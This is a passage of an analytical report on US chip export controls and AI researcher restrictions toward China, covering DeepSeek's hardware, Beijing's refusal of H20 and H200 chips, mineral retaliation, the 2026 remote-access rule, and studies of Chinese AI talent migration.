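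Huawei's role in running the finished model is better established. Huawei says all its Ascend systems support V4 for inference, and DeepSeek tested its new method for letting chips communicate while they calculate on both Nvidia's and Huawei's hardware. Models ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast with this method as with strong existing software, although the version DeepSeek published is for Nvidia's chips. According to TrendForce (2026), three other Chinese chip designers, Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads, also had V4 working on their products the day it was released. A few months later, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) described post-training the V4 models on Huawei's hardware, which is a much smaller job than pre-training them.

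The best support for the provocation claim in DeepSeek's history is that the controls gave the company a reason both to work around a weakened Nvidia chip, the H800, and to adopt a Chinese one, Huawei's Ascend. The years of working around the H800 probably made it easier to adopt Ascend, because software that hides slow communication on an H800 can do the same on an Ascend chip.

The move to Huawei has not ended the shortage. DeepSeek said V4-Pro could cost up to 12 times as much to use as V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", which also limited how many customers it could serve. V4-Pro uses just under four times as many parameters per token as V4-Flash and has under six times as many in total, so the price gap is larger than the difference in size would suggest. DeepSeek expected to lower the price sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems were available, but the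 output of those chips depends on Chinese memory and Chinese factories.

### Judging the case without an unrestricted DeepSeek

To tell whether chip restrictions made DeepSeek efficient, we would need to compare it with a company that had the same engineers and money but free access to chips. No such company exists, and the nearest substitutes differ in important ways. Mistral could buy any chip but had different people and investors. DeepSeek's Chinese competitors faced the same rules, but none of them matched V3 when it appeared, which suggests that scarcity alone is not enough to produce such efficiency. DeepSeek is famous because it succeeded, and a study of every Chinese laboratory that was short of chips in 2023 would probably find many that built weaker models.

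V3 is only one case, but it is enough to show that the 2022 rules did not prevent a Chinese company from training a model close to the best. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* goes further and concludes that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely halt such progress. V3 is weak evidence for that, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that the controls had let through.

If DeepSeek had filled its network with 16,384 chips instead of 2,048, it could have used the same methods to repeat V3's pre-training in about a week, or to do as much arithmetic as V4-Pro required in about three weeks, 16 months before it actually released V4. For the restriction to have left DeepSeek better off, its engineers would have had to be more than eight times less efficient with plentiful chips. A loss that large would cancel nearly the whole saving from mixture of experts, which Google had published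 before the controls began.

The calculation favors the controls by assuming that DeepSeek would have bought that many chips, which would have cost about $490 million at $30,000 each. If the company could have afforded only twice as many chips as it had, a halving of its engineers' efficiency would have canceled the benefit of the extra chips, and a loss of that size is much easier to believe.

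## How China responded when controls were tightened or loosened

Washington has both tightened and loosened its chip rules since April 2025, and each change is a small test of the claim that pursuing an AI lead provokes rivals. If American pressure drives China's push for its own chips, then by Jervis's reasoning about insecure states, the push should weaken when the pressure does. Twice in 2025 Washington let Nvidia sell China a chip that it had previously blocked, and both times Beijing kept most Chinese companies from buying it.

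### The H20: allowed again, but hardly bought

The ban on H20 sales lasted about three months. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) credits the reversal to Jensen Huang, who lobbied President Trump in person.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then explained on television that the goal was to sell Chinese developers enough chips that they would "get addicted to the American technology stack". According to Phenomenal World, the remark so angered Chinese officials that they told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

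The H20 brought in only about $50 million in Nvidia's third quarter of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). A year earlier, Nvidia was selling more than $4 billion of products a quarter in China, where the H20 was its main AI chip. Beijing's instructions probably explain most of the drop, though in late July nobody yet knew when shipments would restart.

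Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai, told CNBC at the time that his company didn't need the chips and had enough computing power for now, as reported in Ta Nea's *Η Κίνα λανσάρει νέο μοντέλο Al με χαμηλότερο κόστος από το DeepSeek* (2025). But Z.ai was already on the Entity List, so American firms could not sell to it without a licence. His remark is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese companies would have bought if both governments had let them.

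### The H200: approved in Washington, held in Hong Kong

Trump made China a better offer on 8 December 2025, when he cleared the H200 for sale there. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they wanted, and considered letting companies import them only if they also bought Chinese chips.

In April 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate hearing that no Chinese company had bought an Nvidia H200 chip yet. The Straits Times' *US-China rivalry over AI and chips intensifies ahead of Trump-Xi summit* quotes his explanation that Beijing was "trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry". A shortage of American licences does not explain the lack of purchases, since Washington approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May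 2026, according to House committee data cited in Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

Beijing relaxed a little in August, and by the autumn Lutnick's "none" was out of date. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in one quarter, according to Financial Express.

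The amounts were still small compared with the stock held in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), citing two unnamed sources, put that stock at about 600,000 H200s. Even if all ten companies that Washington had approved had received 10,000 chips each, the total would have been a sixth of that. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason.

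Chinese buyers still wanted Nvidia's H200 chips. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) found a university procurement notice from October that listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each, or about $60,000. That is about 50% more than the $40,000 Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's far faster B300. The price quoted in mainland China for a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, though a quote doesn't show that anyone paid that price.

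Beijing refused the H200s to keep customers for Huawei and its Chinese competitors, and so gave up a lot of computing power, at least for a time. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong equaled about 13% of all the compute that the Institute for Progress attributes to China, and about two-thirds of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The refusal slowed Chinese AI developers in 2026, whatever its effect on Chinese chips in 2030.

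### A loosening that Chinese companies used

Beijing was far less strict about Chinese companies using American chips abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* describes that decision as allowing Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips abroad, but Washington had not previously banned such rentals.

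Chinese companies took full advantage of their access to American chips, and Beijing does not seem to have stopped them. Beijing also set a condition that most H200s stay outside the mainland. Chinese officials apparently accept that Chinese models are trained on American chips, as long as Chinese data centres don't fill up with them.

Chinese companies bought American compute when both governments let them, at home in 2024 and in Malaysia in 2026. The Chinese government resisted American compute in the home market, which Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers need.

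### What the reversals can show

When Washington loosened its controls, Beijing moved from subsidising Chinese chips to obstructing American ones. This is consistent with a push for domestic chips that never depended on the controls, but also with one that the controls started or strengthened and that would now continue without them.

However, neither offer was very conciliatory. Washington allowed H20 sales only a few months after banning them. Officials seem to have approved the H200 partly to slow China's push for independence, and Lutnick said openly that he wanted China to depend on American technology. Chinese planners would refuse chips offered on those terms whether they feared being cut off or simply wanted a domestic chip industry. The refusals are strong evidence that Beijing does not always relax when Washington does, but we can infer little from them about its reasons.

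Better evidence would have to come from things on which the two explanations disagree:

| Evidence | If the drive was always independent | If the controls made it lasting |
|---|---|---|
| When officials first planned to limit Nvidia's sales | Before October 2022 | After October 2022 |
| Reasons they gave one another | Building an industry | Risk of being cut off |
| Foreign products that Washington never restricted and that Chinese firms can now match | Beijing pushes them out too | Beijing mostly leaves them alone |

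Nvidia dominated the Chinese market before 2023, so if Beijing already planned to shut it out, it had not acted on the plan. Beijing has also not forced developers off American software frameworks, which Washington does not restrict. These facts favour the view that the controls changed Beijing's policy. But before 2022 no Chinese chip was good enough to protect, and a government that meant to replace Nvidia would have waited for one. It is also possible that Beijing already planned to replace Nvidia and the controls sped this up, because they sent customers to Huawei and so protecting it made sense sooner.

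Whether Beijing always meant to replace Nvidia or adopted that policy because of the controls matters for judging the rules of 2022, but much less for deciding what to do now. If Beijing always meant to replace Nvidia, selling it more chips adds to China's compute and creates little dependence. If the controls produced the policy, they damaged American interests, but lifting them does not undo the damage. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, notes that Chinese agencies and industry associations often oppose a return to American suppliers even when Washington eases its rules. He offers this as evidence that the controls backfired, but it also undermines his proposal to win back influence through the market, because American companies cannot win customers whose government will not let them buy. Castro is president of ITIF, whose supporters include corporations.

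### Minerals as an answer to chip rules

When the United States tightened its controls, China sometimes responded by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs. This retaliation can hurt the United States even if the controls don't spur China to build better models or more chips.

| American measure | Beijing's first answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024: controls on HBM and more chipmaking tools | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, the same month | Beijing suspended the ban in November 2025 |
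| 30 September 2025: affiliates rule | Wider controls on rare earths and battery materials, 9 October | Both governments suspended their measures in November 2025 |
| 16 November 2026: remote-access rule | Threat of countermeasures, 17 November | Beijing extended its suspension of the December 2024 ban, 24 November |

To stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries, the affiliates rule extended American licence requirements to any foreign company at least half owned by listed organisations. Stakes were added together, so a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another was also covered. Nine days after BIS published the rule, Beijing announced its wider mineral controls. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October and, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), agreed to suspend the rule in exchange for a suspension of the mineral controls.

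BIS has since extended the pause to 10 January 2027 without repealing or revising the rule, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). China's mineral controls have therefore kept an American control out of force for more than a year. This is the clearest case of retaliation directly weakening a policy meant to secure a lead.

The earlier ban had caused shortages in the United States. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that some companies rerouted shipments through third countries, much as Chinese buyers did with Nvidia's chips. China makes 99% of the world's primary gallium. Gallium is used mainly in power electronics and radio chips, and germanium in infrared optics and optical fibre, so losing them would probably hurt American industry and the armed forces more than it would slow AI training.

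The United States would have faced some of the damage even if it had never restricted chips. In April 2025 Beijing restricted exports of seven rare-earth elements in response to Trump's tariffs, and *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) finds that rare-earth shipments are still far below their level before the trade war escalated that year.

China's mineral controls provoked the United States, much as American chip controls provoked China. Washington took an ownership stake in the Mountain Pass rare-earth mine in California, agreed to buy its output for ten years and loosened rules on mining public land. Western governments also began paying for refineries. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) predicted that none of the new projects would reach scale within a year. Being cut off raised American effort quickly but American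 supply slowly, as has also happened in Chinese chipmaking.

On 7 April 2026 Beijing broadened its legal basis for retaliation with new regulations on industrial and supply-chain security, which allow countermeasures against "discriminatory restrictions" by foreign governments. Hu Xinyue of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told The Straits Times that they were China's first regulations devoted to the subject. She expected Beijing to use tools such as rare earths mainly as bargaining chips. Later that month the commerce ministry threatened "necessary measures" over a bill in Congress that would tighten controls on chipmaking tools.

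Alicia Garcia Herrero of the bank Natixis argued in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that Beijing saw Trump as its best protection against officials who wanted harsher curbs, and that new rare-earth controls would destroy the truce. Her reading fits what happened in November. The ministry said that the remote-access rule broke understandings between the two presidents, but a week later Beijing extended its suspension of the ban on critical mineral exports until 27 January 2027. Exporters still need licences and may not supply the American military, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

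The threat of Chinese retaliation can delay controls even if China never carries it out. According to American press reports summarised in Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump put off tougher chip limits before the November summit and told reporters he did not want to "insult China just before you get there". Supporters of tight controls would see this delay as the real harm of retaliation, since the rules might have preserved the lead, while people who think the controls backfire would see it as a benefit.

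### First effects of the remote-access rule

The rule of 16 November 2026 is easier to judge than the 2022 rules, because its timing owed much to an American scandal. Reports had linked Huang to a Chinese businesswoman whose dealings raised concerns about smuggled chips, and he had resigned four days before the rule. Nothing like the launch of ChatGPT happened in the same weeks, but the rule did overlap with American companies' efforts, already months old, to make distillation harder.

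The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. Companies that were renting restricted amounts of compute to Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence or stop serving them, though Mint reports an exemption for chips used for social media and other commercial purposes. BIS had previously advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited the practice. This gives Chinese companies that relied on the older advice another reason not to depend on American permission.

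| Company | Effect | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | A future generation of its Hunyuan model may take longer | Its president, to analysts |
| Alibaba | May cut its long-term plan for data centres; will train its Qwen models more on its own chips | Its chief executive |
| ByteDance | Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that would serve it | Press report |
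| Moonshot | Gap between major releases may grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas compute | Unnamed source |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5, due in November, may slip to early 2027 or later | Unnamed source |

"It sets everyone back in China," Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Statements like Lau's and that of Alibaba's Eddie Wu deserve some weight because leaders of listed companies seldom alarm investors without cause. But they are forecasts made within days of the rule, and they might also help persuade Washington that its controls have gone far enough.

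The rule is not the only cause of Z.ai's delay. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month, but The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that better safeguards against distillation were already holding the model up. The new rule could add months to the delay. The rule's effect on Moonshot is clearer because Moonshot rents most of its training compute and prefers overseas providers, but the company's estimate assumes that it loses that compute completely.

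Small developers have the most to lose. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are believed to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips and get first access to the best Chinese ones, according to Hindustan Times. Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek are unprofitable and need to keep releasing new models to attract investors. Several of these companies also publish their models' weights, so a rule that hurts them could leave other Chinese developers with fewer models to build on.

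Suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that some distributors now refuse to sell chips to any company that rents even a little compute to Chinese customers. American exporters overreacted to the 2007 rule on military goods in the same way.

There are early signs of the response the critics predict. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, which developers have mostly avoided. Tencent will probably spend much more on Chinese chips in 2027. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Global Times that companies that had planned to run finished models on the H200 would have to revise their plans. This is fairly easy because Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already handle much of this work, but training a leading model on them is much harder.

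Moonshot is also looking for compute in Europe, and Hutong Research, a Chinese consultancy, thinks middlemen could lease it in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. A company that finds enough Nvidia chips abroad will have less reason to switch to Huawei. Strict enforcement should therefore set Chinese companies back more in the short term and push them harder towards Chinese chips than lax enforcement, which would do little of either.

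The cost to Nvidia looks small so far. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could take $44 billion to $62 billion off Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But Colette Kress, who was running the company during Huang's brief absence, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for chips. If she is right, the rule will not cut American research budgets in the way ITIF fears, and some of the chips that Chinese companies were renting may go to American companies.

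Beijing's decision on the chips in Hong Kong will be the next test of its priorities. Chinese developers are losing rented compute, and officials could let in 600,000 H200s by approving their import. Approval would show that the policy of self-reliance gives way when Chinese AI companies are short enough of chips. If the chips stay in Hong Kong through the spring, that would show Beijing cares more about the market for Chinese processors than about keeping its best models close to the American ones.

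## US restrictions on Chinese researchers and the AI talent gap

Export controls keep chips out of China, but a Chinese researcher whom the United States turns away can still work in China. This is the main reason to think that restrictions on researchers could shrink an American lead. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites a finding by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, that 38% of the top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. The case for restrictions is that some of these researchers take American knowledge home, by stealing it or by changing jobs.

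Restrictions can narrow the gap if Chinese students stop coming, if researchers already in the United States leave, or if those who stay become less productive. They also end joint projects, which hurts both countries and could widen or narrow the gap.

### American measures since 2018

| Date | Measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, asks universities to look into undisclosed foreign funding | Investigations of 214 scientists by July 2021, 90% of them involving China |
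| November 2018 | The Justice Department starts the China Initiative against economic espionage | The department ended it in February 2022 |
| May 2020 | Proclamation 10043 bars graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military | The Biden administration kept it |
| May 2025 | The State Department says it will "aggressively" revoke Chinese students' visas | By September President Trump was defending a plan to admit 600,000 Chinese students |
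| September 2025 | $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, a visa for skilled workers | In November 2026 the press reported a proposal for fees above $100,000 on some petitions |
| July 2026 | The administration proposes tighter visa rules for foreign students and Chinese journalists | Legal experts criticised the proposals |
| October 2026 | Inquiry into universities' use of the J-1, a visa for visiting students and scholars | The Labor Department served subpoenas |

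Few China Initiative cases included espionage charges. Many were against researchers who had taken federal grants without disclosing Chinese posts or income. Flynn and colleagues count 77 cases, and *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* reports that about two dozen academic scientists faced charges. The best-known defendant was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT. His laboratory closed after his arrest in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. In the editorial *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), editor of the Science journals, found little if any evidence that the programme had caught anyone passing trade secrets to China. The programme could still have had a deterrent effect, which would not show up in court cases.

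Proclamation 10043 works through visa officers and border checks, so its effects are harder to count. MIT Technology Review (2024) noted reports that border officers had questioned quite a few Chinese graduate students or refused them entry while a policy from Trump's first term remained in place.

Trump's welcome to 600,000 Chinese students was a sharp change of tone. According to hronika.info's *Трамп настаивает на выдаче 600 тысяч виз китайским студентам* (2025), he called a ban on Chinese students insulting and said that admitting them would help smaller American colleges. But the number of student visas for Chinese nationals fell to 40,034, 34% below the 2024 figure of 61,075, according to LaChance (2026), *Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump*, an article on a conservative website. The count includes students of every subject, few of whom would have become AI researchers.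 In July 2026 a Fox News opinion piece, *If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?*, was still urging Trump to withdraw the offer. Quaggin (2026), in *US to toughen up visa regulations for Chinese journalists, foreign students*, reported that the administration defended its new visa proposals as protection against fraud and threats to national security.

The measures of October 2026 had a different purpose. Vice President JD Vance said that universities were using J-1 visas to undercut American researchers' wages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House cracks down on student visas at Stanford and Caltech* (2026). The inquiry covers Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Harvard and several other universities. On the same day, the administration stopped Microsoft, Adobe and six other companies from sponsoring their H-1B employees for permanent residence. Four of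 the eight companies are Indian and none is Chinese, so the administration was evidently not targeting China.

The H-1B fee also applies to all nationalities, and so would a $70,000 charge that the administration has proposed for foreign graduates who want work experience after their studies. Neither is a lead-seeking policy, since neither is meant to keep the United States ahead of China, but both could drive away Chinese researchers, along with many others. Hindustan Times' *US universities face international student enrollment decline* reports that foreign enrolment at Ohio State University fell by nearly 13% this autumn, to its lowest level in 16 years. The government disputes that there is a general decline. Business Today's *Trump visa crackdown and proposed $70,000 work fees drive foreign students away* quotes the Department of Homeland Security as calling an educators' association's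 figures "completely misleading".

### China's efforts to attract and keep people

Beijing has tried for years to bring Chinese scientists home through recruitment schemes such as the Thousand Talents Program. On 1 October 2025 it also introduced the K visa, which lets young foreign scientists and engineers enter without a Chinese employer to sponsor them. Beijing had announced the visa in August, a month before the American H-1B fee, so it cannot have been a response to the fee, although many commentators contrasted the two.

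Since early 2026, Beijing has also restricted foreign travel by top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, as it had long done with nuclear scientists and executives of state firms. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips. Rules that took effect on 15 September also allow exit bans on people whom the authorities consider a danger to the country's industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

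Chinese officials grew more worried about losing technology and people after Meta bought Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots, for $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Both governments treat AI researchers as a possible source of leaks, but Washington worries about Chinese researchers entering the US, while Beijing worries about them leaving China.

Chinese planning had become less outward-looking before these travel rules. A Quincy Institute brief points out that the 2016–20 five-year plan had a separate programme for international cooperation in science and technology, while the two plans since have had no such section. The brief cautions that this does not prove Beijing no longer values cooperation.

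### What lost collaboration cost each side

Joint technical research between the United States and China peaked in 2019 and then declined, according to *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian think tank ASPI. The United States remained China's largest research partner.

*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) measured the harm to China by comparing Chinese researchers who had often written papers with Americans, and never with Europeans, with Chinese researchers who had done the reverse. After 2018, the first group received 6% fewer citations a year than the second, in relative terms, and published about 9% fewer papers in leading journals. They found new co-authors, but weaker ones. The losses were largest for the most productive researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominated.

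Aghion and colleagues found that for a paper with one American among four authors, losing the American reduced output by about a whole paper, four times the American's share of the authorship. Scaled up to the whole country, this implies that China published about 60,000 papers in leading journals in 2021 instead of 72,000. That estimate is rough because it attributes the whole fall in joint papers to American policy, when the pandemic also kept scientists apart. By the same reasoning, China's total publications were only about 4% lower than they would otherwise have been, and Aghion and colleagues call the national effect modest because China's output kept rising.

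American science also suffered. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studies the NIH investigations by comparing 35,140 American life scientists who had written papers with colleagues in China to 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. From 2019, the scientists with Chinese partners published almost as many papers as before, but citations to their work fell by about 10% relative to the comparison group, a decline that began before the pandemic. In interviews, several scientists said they had become reluctant to start projects with Chinese partners and had moved to other topics, which made them somewhat less productive.

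On this evidence, China may have lost more than the United States. The effects per researcher were of similar size, but in 2018 about 146,000 Chinese researchers worked with Americans, while 99,000 Americans worked with Chinese researchers. That is a point in favour of the restrictions if they were meant to slow Chinese science relative to American science.

Flynn and colleagues, by contrast, found that researchers in China who had relied on American science saw little or no fall in output, while ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8% to 11% less productive and were 10% more likely to stop publishing. The two sets of results are compatible because a Chinese scientist who loses an American co-author loses that person's skills, but one who only builds on American papers can still read them.

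None of these studies is about AI, and the one on American losses covers only medicine and biology. Companies that build leading AI models depend more on their employees' unpublished knowledge than on joint papers. The number of Chinese researchers working in American laboratories therefore probably matters more for the gap than the number who write papers with Americans.

### Departures from the United States

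*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), later published in PNAS, traced migration through the addresses that scientists give on their papers. The published version identified 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in the United States and left between 2010 and 2021, according to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary by Stanford SCCEI.

| | 2010 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
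| Scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States | 900 | 2,621 |
| Share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong | 48% | 67% |
| Number who went there, by multiplication | about 430 | about 1,760 |

The study reports that departures rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, but they had already been rising. If the 75% compares 2021 with 2018, there were about 1,500 departures in 2018, and the number had grown by about 6.6% a year since 2010. At that rate, there would have been about 1,800 departures in 2021. The actual figure was about 800 higher, so by this estimate about 30% of that year's departures were above the earlier trend. Even this is uncertain, because the pandemic disrupted travel and jobs.

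The study identifies people by Chinese surnames, so it also includes Chinese Americans and people from Taiwan or Singapore. More than 1,000 of those who left in 2021 were life scientists, so the departures provide little direct evidence about AI.

The same researchers surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, mostly because they feared legal trouble over mistakes in the forms. Engineers and computer scientists were more likely than others to want to avoid grants, and junior faculty were more likely to consider leaving.

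Xie and colleagues warn that their sample was not random and probably exaggerates the harm, since people with the strongest feelings were the most likely to respond. Thinking about leaving is also different from leaving. The researchers say that far fewer scientists have returned to China than have stayed, and 89% of those surveyed wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. The grant figures may matter more for American research in the short run, because a scientist who stays but gives up federal money will probably do less research.

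Individual cases can still be important. Song-Chun Zhu, a leading computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced in 2019 that he would return to China, and he became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. An article thanking Trump for sending Zhu home circulated widely on Chinese social media.

### Where the top AI researchers work

The best data on AI researchers come from the Global AI Talent Tracker, which MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's research arm, first published in 2020. MacroPolo randomly selected 175 papers accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and traced the education and employers of their 675 authors. It used the country of each author's first degree as a rough guide to origin.

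One hundred of the 675 had first degrees from China and worked or studied at American institutions. Six years later, 87 of them were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Sheehan and Zhuang (2025). Of those still at American institutions, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

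This is close to the earlier pattern. Georgetown University's CSET had found that 91% of Chinese students who earned AI doctorates in the United States were still there five years later. Because the Carnegie group had only 100 people, its true rate could plausibly be between about 79% and 92%. Carnegie also classified institutions by the location of their headquarters, so someone working in an American company's Beijing laboratory could count as having stayed in the United States.

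China gained more from the ten who left than their number suggests, because some of them are very influential. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. Another returnee started a company, two took senior posts at large technology firms, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

Fewer of the next generation seem to be coming. MacroPolo repeated its study with the NeurIPS papers of 2022:

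| Top AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Work at American institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Work at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Have a first degree from China | 29% | nearly half |
| Share of those in the United States with a first degree from China | 27% | 38% |
| Chinese-educated and in the United States, as a share of everyone sampled | 16% | 16% |

The last row is calculated from the others (59% of 27%, and 42% of 38%). Chinese-educated researchers in the United States made up the same share of the world's top group in both years. The whole Chinese-educated group had grown much larger, but nearly all of that growth was in China. Sheehan and Zhuang note that the 2022 study does not include the proportion of Chinese-educated researchers who stayed in China. The published figures imply that the proportion working in the United States fell from 56% to about a third.

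So the United States kept its Chinese researchers but missed most of a large increase in their number. Had it still attracted 56% of them, Chinese researchers in the United States would have made up over a quarter of the whole sample in 2022. Conference papers are only a rough measure of talent, though, and many Americans at the leading companies no longer publish their best work, so secrecy may explain some of the apparent American decline.

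### DeepSeek's authors

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found career records for 201 researchers named on the first five papers from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Of these, 111 had never studied or worked outside China, and 49 had spent time at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution extended the study to seven papers and 271 researchers. The share who had never studied or worked outside China was almost unchanged at 53.5%, and 80 researchers had some American experience. Those 80 were the most cited group, and most of them now work in China.

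The Hoover researchers' data cannot support their conclusion that the United States has a retention problem. Most of the US-trained authors in their sample had returned to China, but the sample included only people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so a Chinese researcher who stayed at Google would never appear in it. Carnegie's researchers avoided this problem by choosing their sample before anyone knew who would leave. In that sample, nearly nine people stayed in the United States for each one who returned to China.

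The study's evidence that China can train such people itself is much stronger. It may even be understated, because the study relied on OpenAlex, an automatic catalogue of research that can confuse people with the same name and so give them false American ties. Some of the authors placed in the United States are listed as working for a children's hospital or a drug company, which is odd for people who had recently helped build a language model.

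The minority of DeepSeek's researchers with American training had an outsized academic record, which gives supporters of restrictions an argument. But while a complete ban would have prevented ten of the hundred researchers in Carnegie's study from taking American training to China, the United States would also have lost the 87 who stayed, and many of them would have worked in China instead. China would have been worse off only if ten researchers with American training were worth more to it than several dozen without. Narrow screening of people with military ties is easier to defend because it would exclude far fewer of those who would have stayed.

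### How much of the change is American policy

Chinese universities, salaries and laboratories have improved so much that more researchers would have stayed in China regardless of US policy. Xie and colleagues found that by 2018, before the China Initiative could have had any effect, the number of junior scientists returning to China each year was four to five times its 2005–10 level. By 2021 it was five to six times that level in most fields. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that an ambitious researcher now has many chances to do leading AI work in China, but had few five or ten years ago.

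Flynn and colleagues come closest to separating the two causes. They used the online CVs of 129,223 people who began doctorates in science and engineering between 2008 and 2019, and chose comparison groups meant to remove the effect of China's own progress. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme. Those who entered were 4% less likely to stay in the United States after graduating.

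Applying that 15% to the AI figures gives a rough estimate. If hostility had not reduced the flow, about 40% of Chinese-educated top researchers would have been in the United States in 2022, instead of 34%. American hostility would then explain about 6 points of the 22-point fall since 2019, or a little over a quarter. This could be too high, since many people in the 2022 sample had moved before 2016, or too low, since the CV data stop in 2019, before Proclamation 10043 and the pandemic. It is close to the 30% of departures in 2021 that exceeded the earlier trend. Both figures suggest that American actions made a real difference but that most of the change had other causes.

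Flynn and colleagues also doubt that formal restrictions caused most of the decline, which they attribute mainly to perceived hostility. The decline began around 2016, before most of the measures existed, and earlier research had found no rise in visa refusals for Chinese students. It also affected people the measures did not target, including ethnically Chinese scientists from other countries. Applications and enrolments fell more in Republican-leaning states. If Flynn and colleagues are right, lifting visa rules without changing the rhetoric will not bring the students back.

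Many of the students who avoided the United States went to other English-speaking countries, so China did not gain them, at least not immediately. This weakens the argument that American restrictions strengthen China, though losing these students can still shrink the US lead.

A student deterred from coming to the United States in 2026 would probably have finished a doctorate in the early 2030s, so the visa cuts of the past two years can have had little effect on today's models. They would matter most to people who expect the race to last another decade. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, argues that the United States could make up for closing its doors only with large new spending on laboratories and training, and he sees limited evidence of such spending.

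### Chip shortages as a reason to leave China

Export controls may draw Chinese researchers toward American companies, while visa restrictions do the opposite. Training very large models takes many chips, and American companies have far more of them. If the remote-access rule of November 2026 doubles the time between Moonshot's releases, as the company fears, its engineers will run fewer experiments and may look for work where they can run more. No migration study yet covers the months since the rule. Beijing's travel limits do not show that a chip shortage was driving people out, because Beijing imposed them before the rule.

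US chip controls make American laboratories more attractive to Chinese AI engineers, but immigration policy makes it harder for those engineers to join them. An engineer in Beijing who is tired of waiting for chips would need a visa, and the American employer might have to pay $100,000 or more for the petition.

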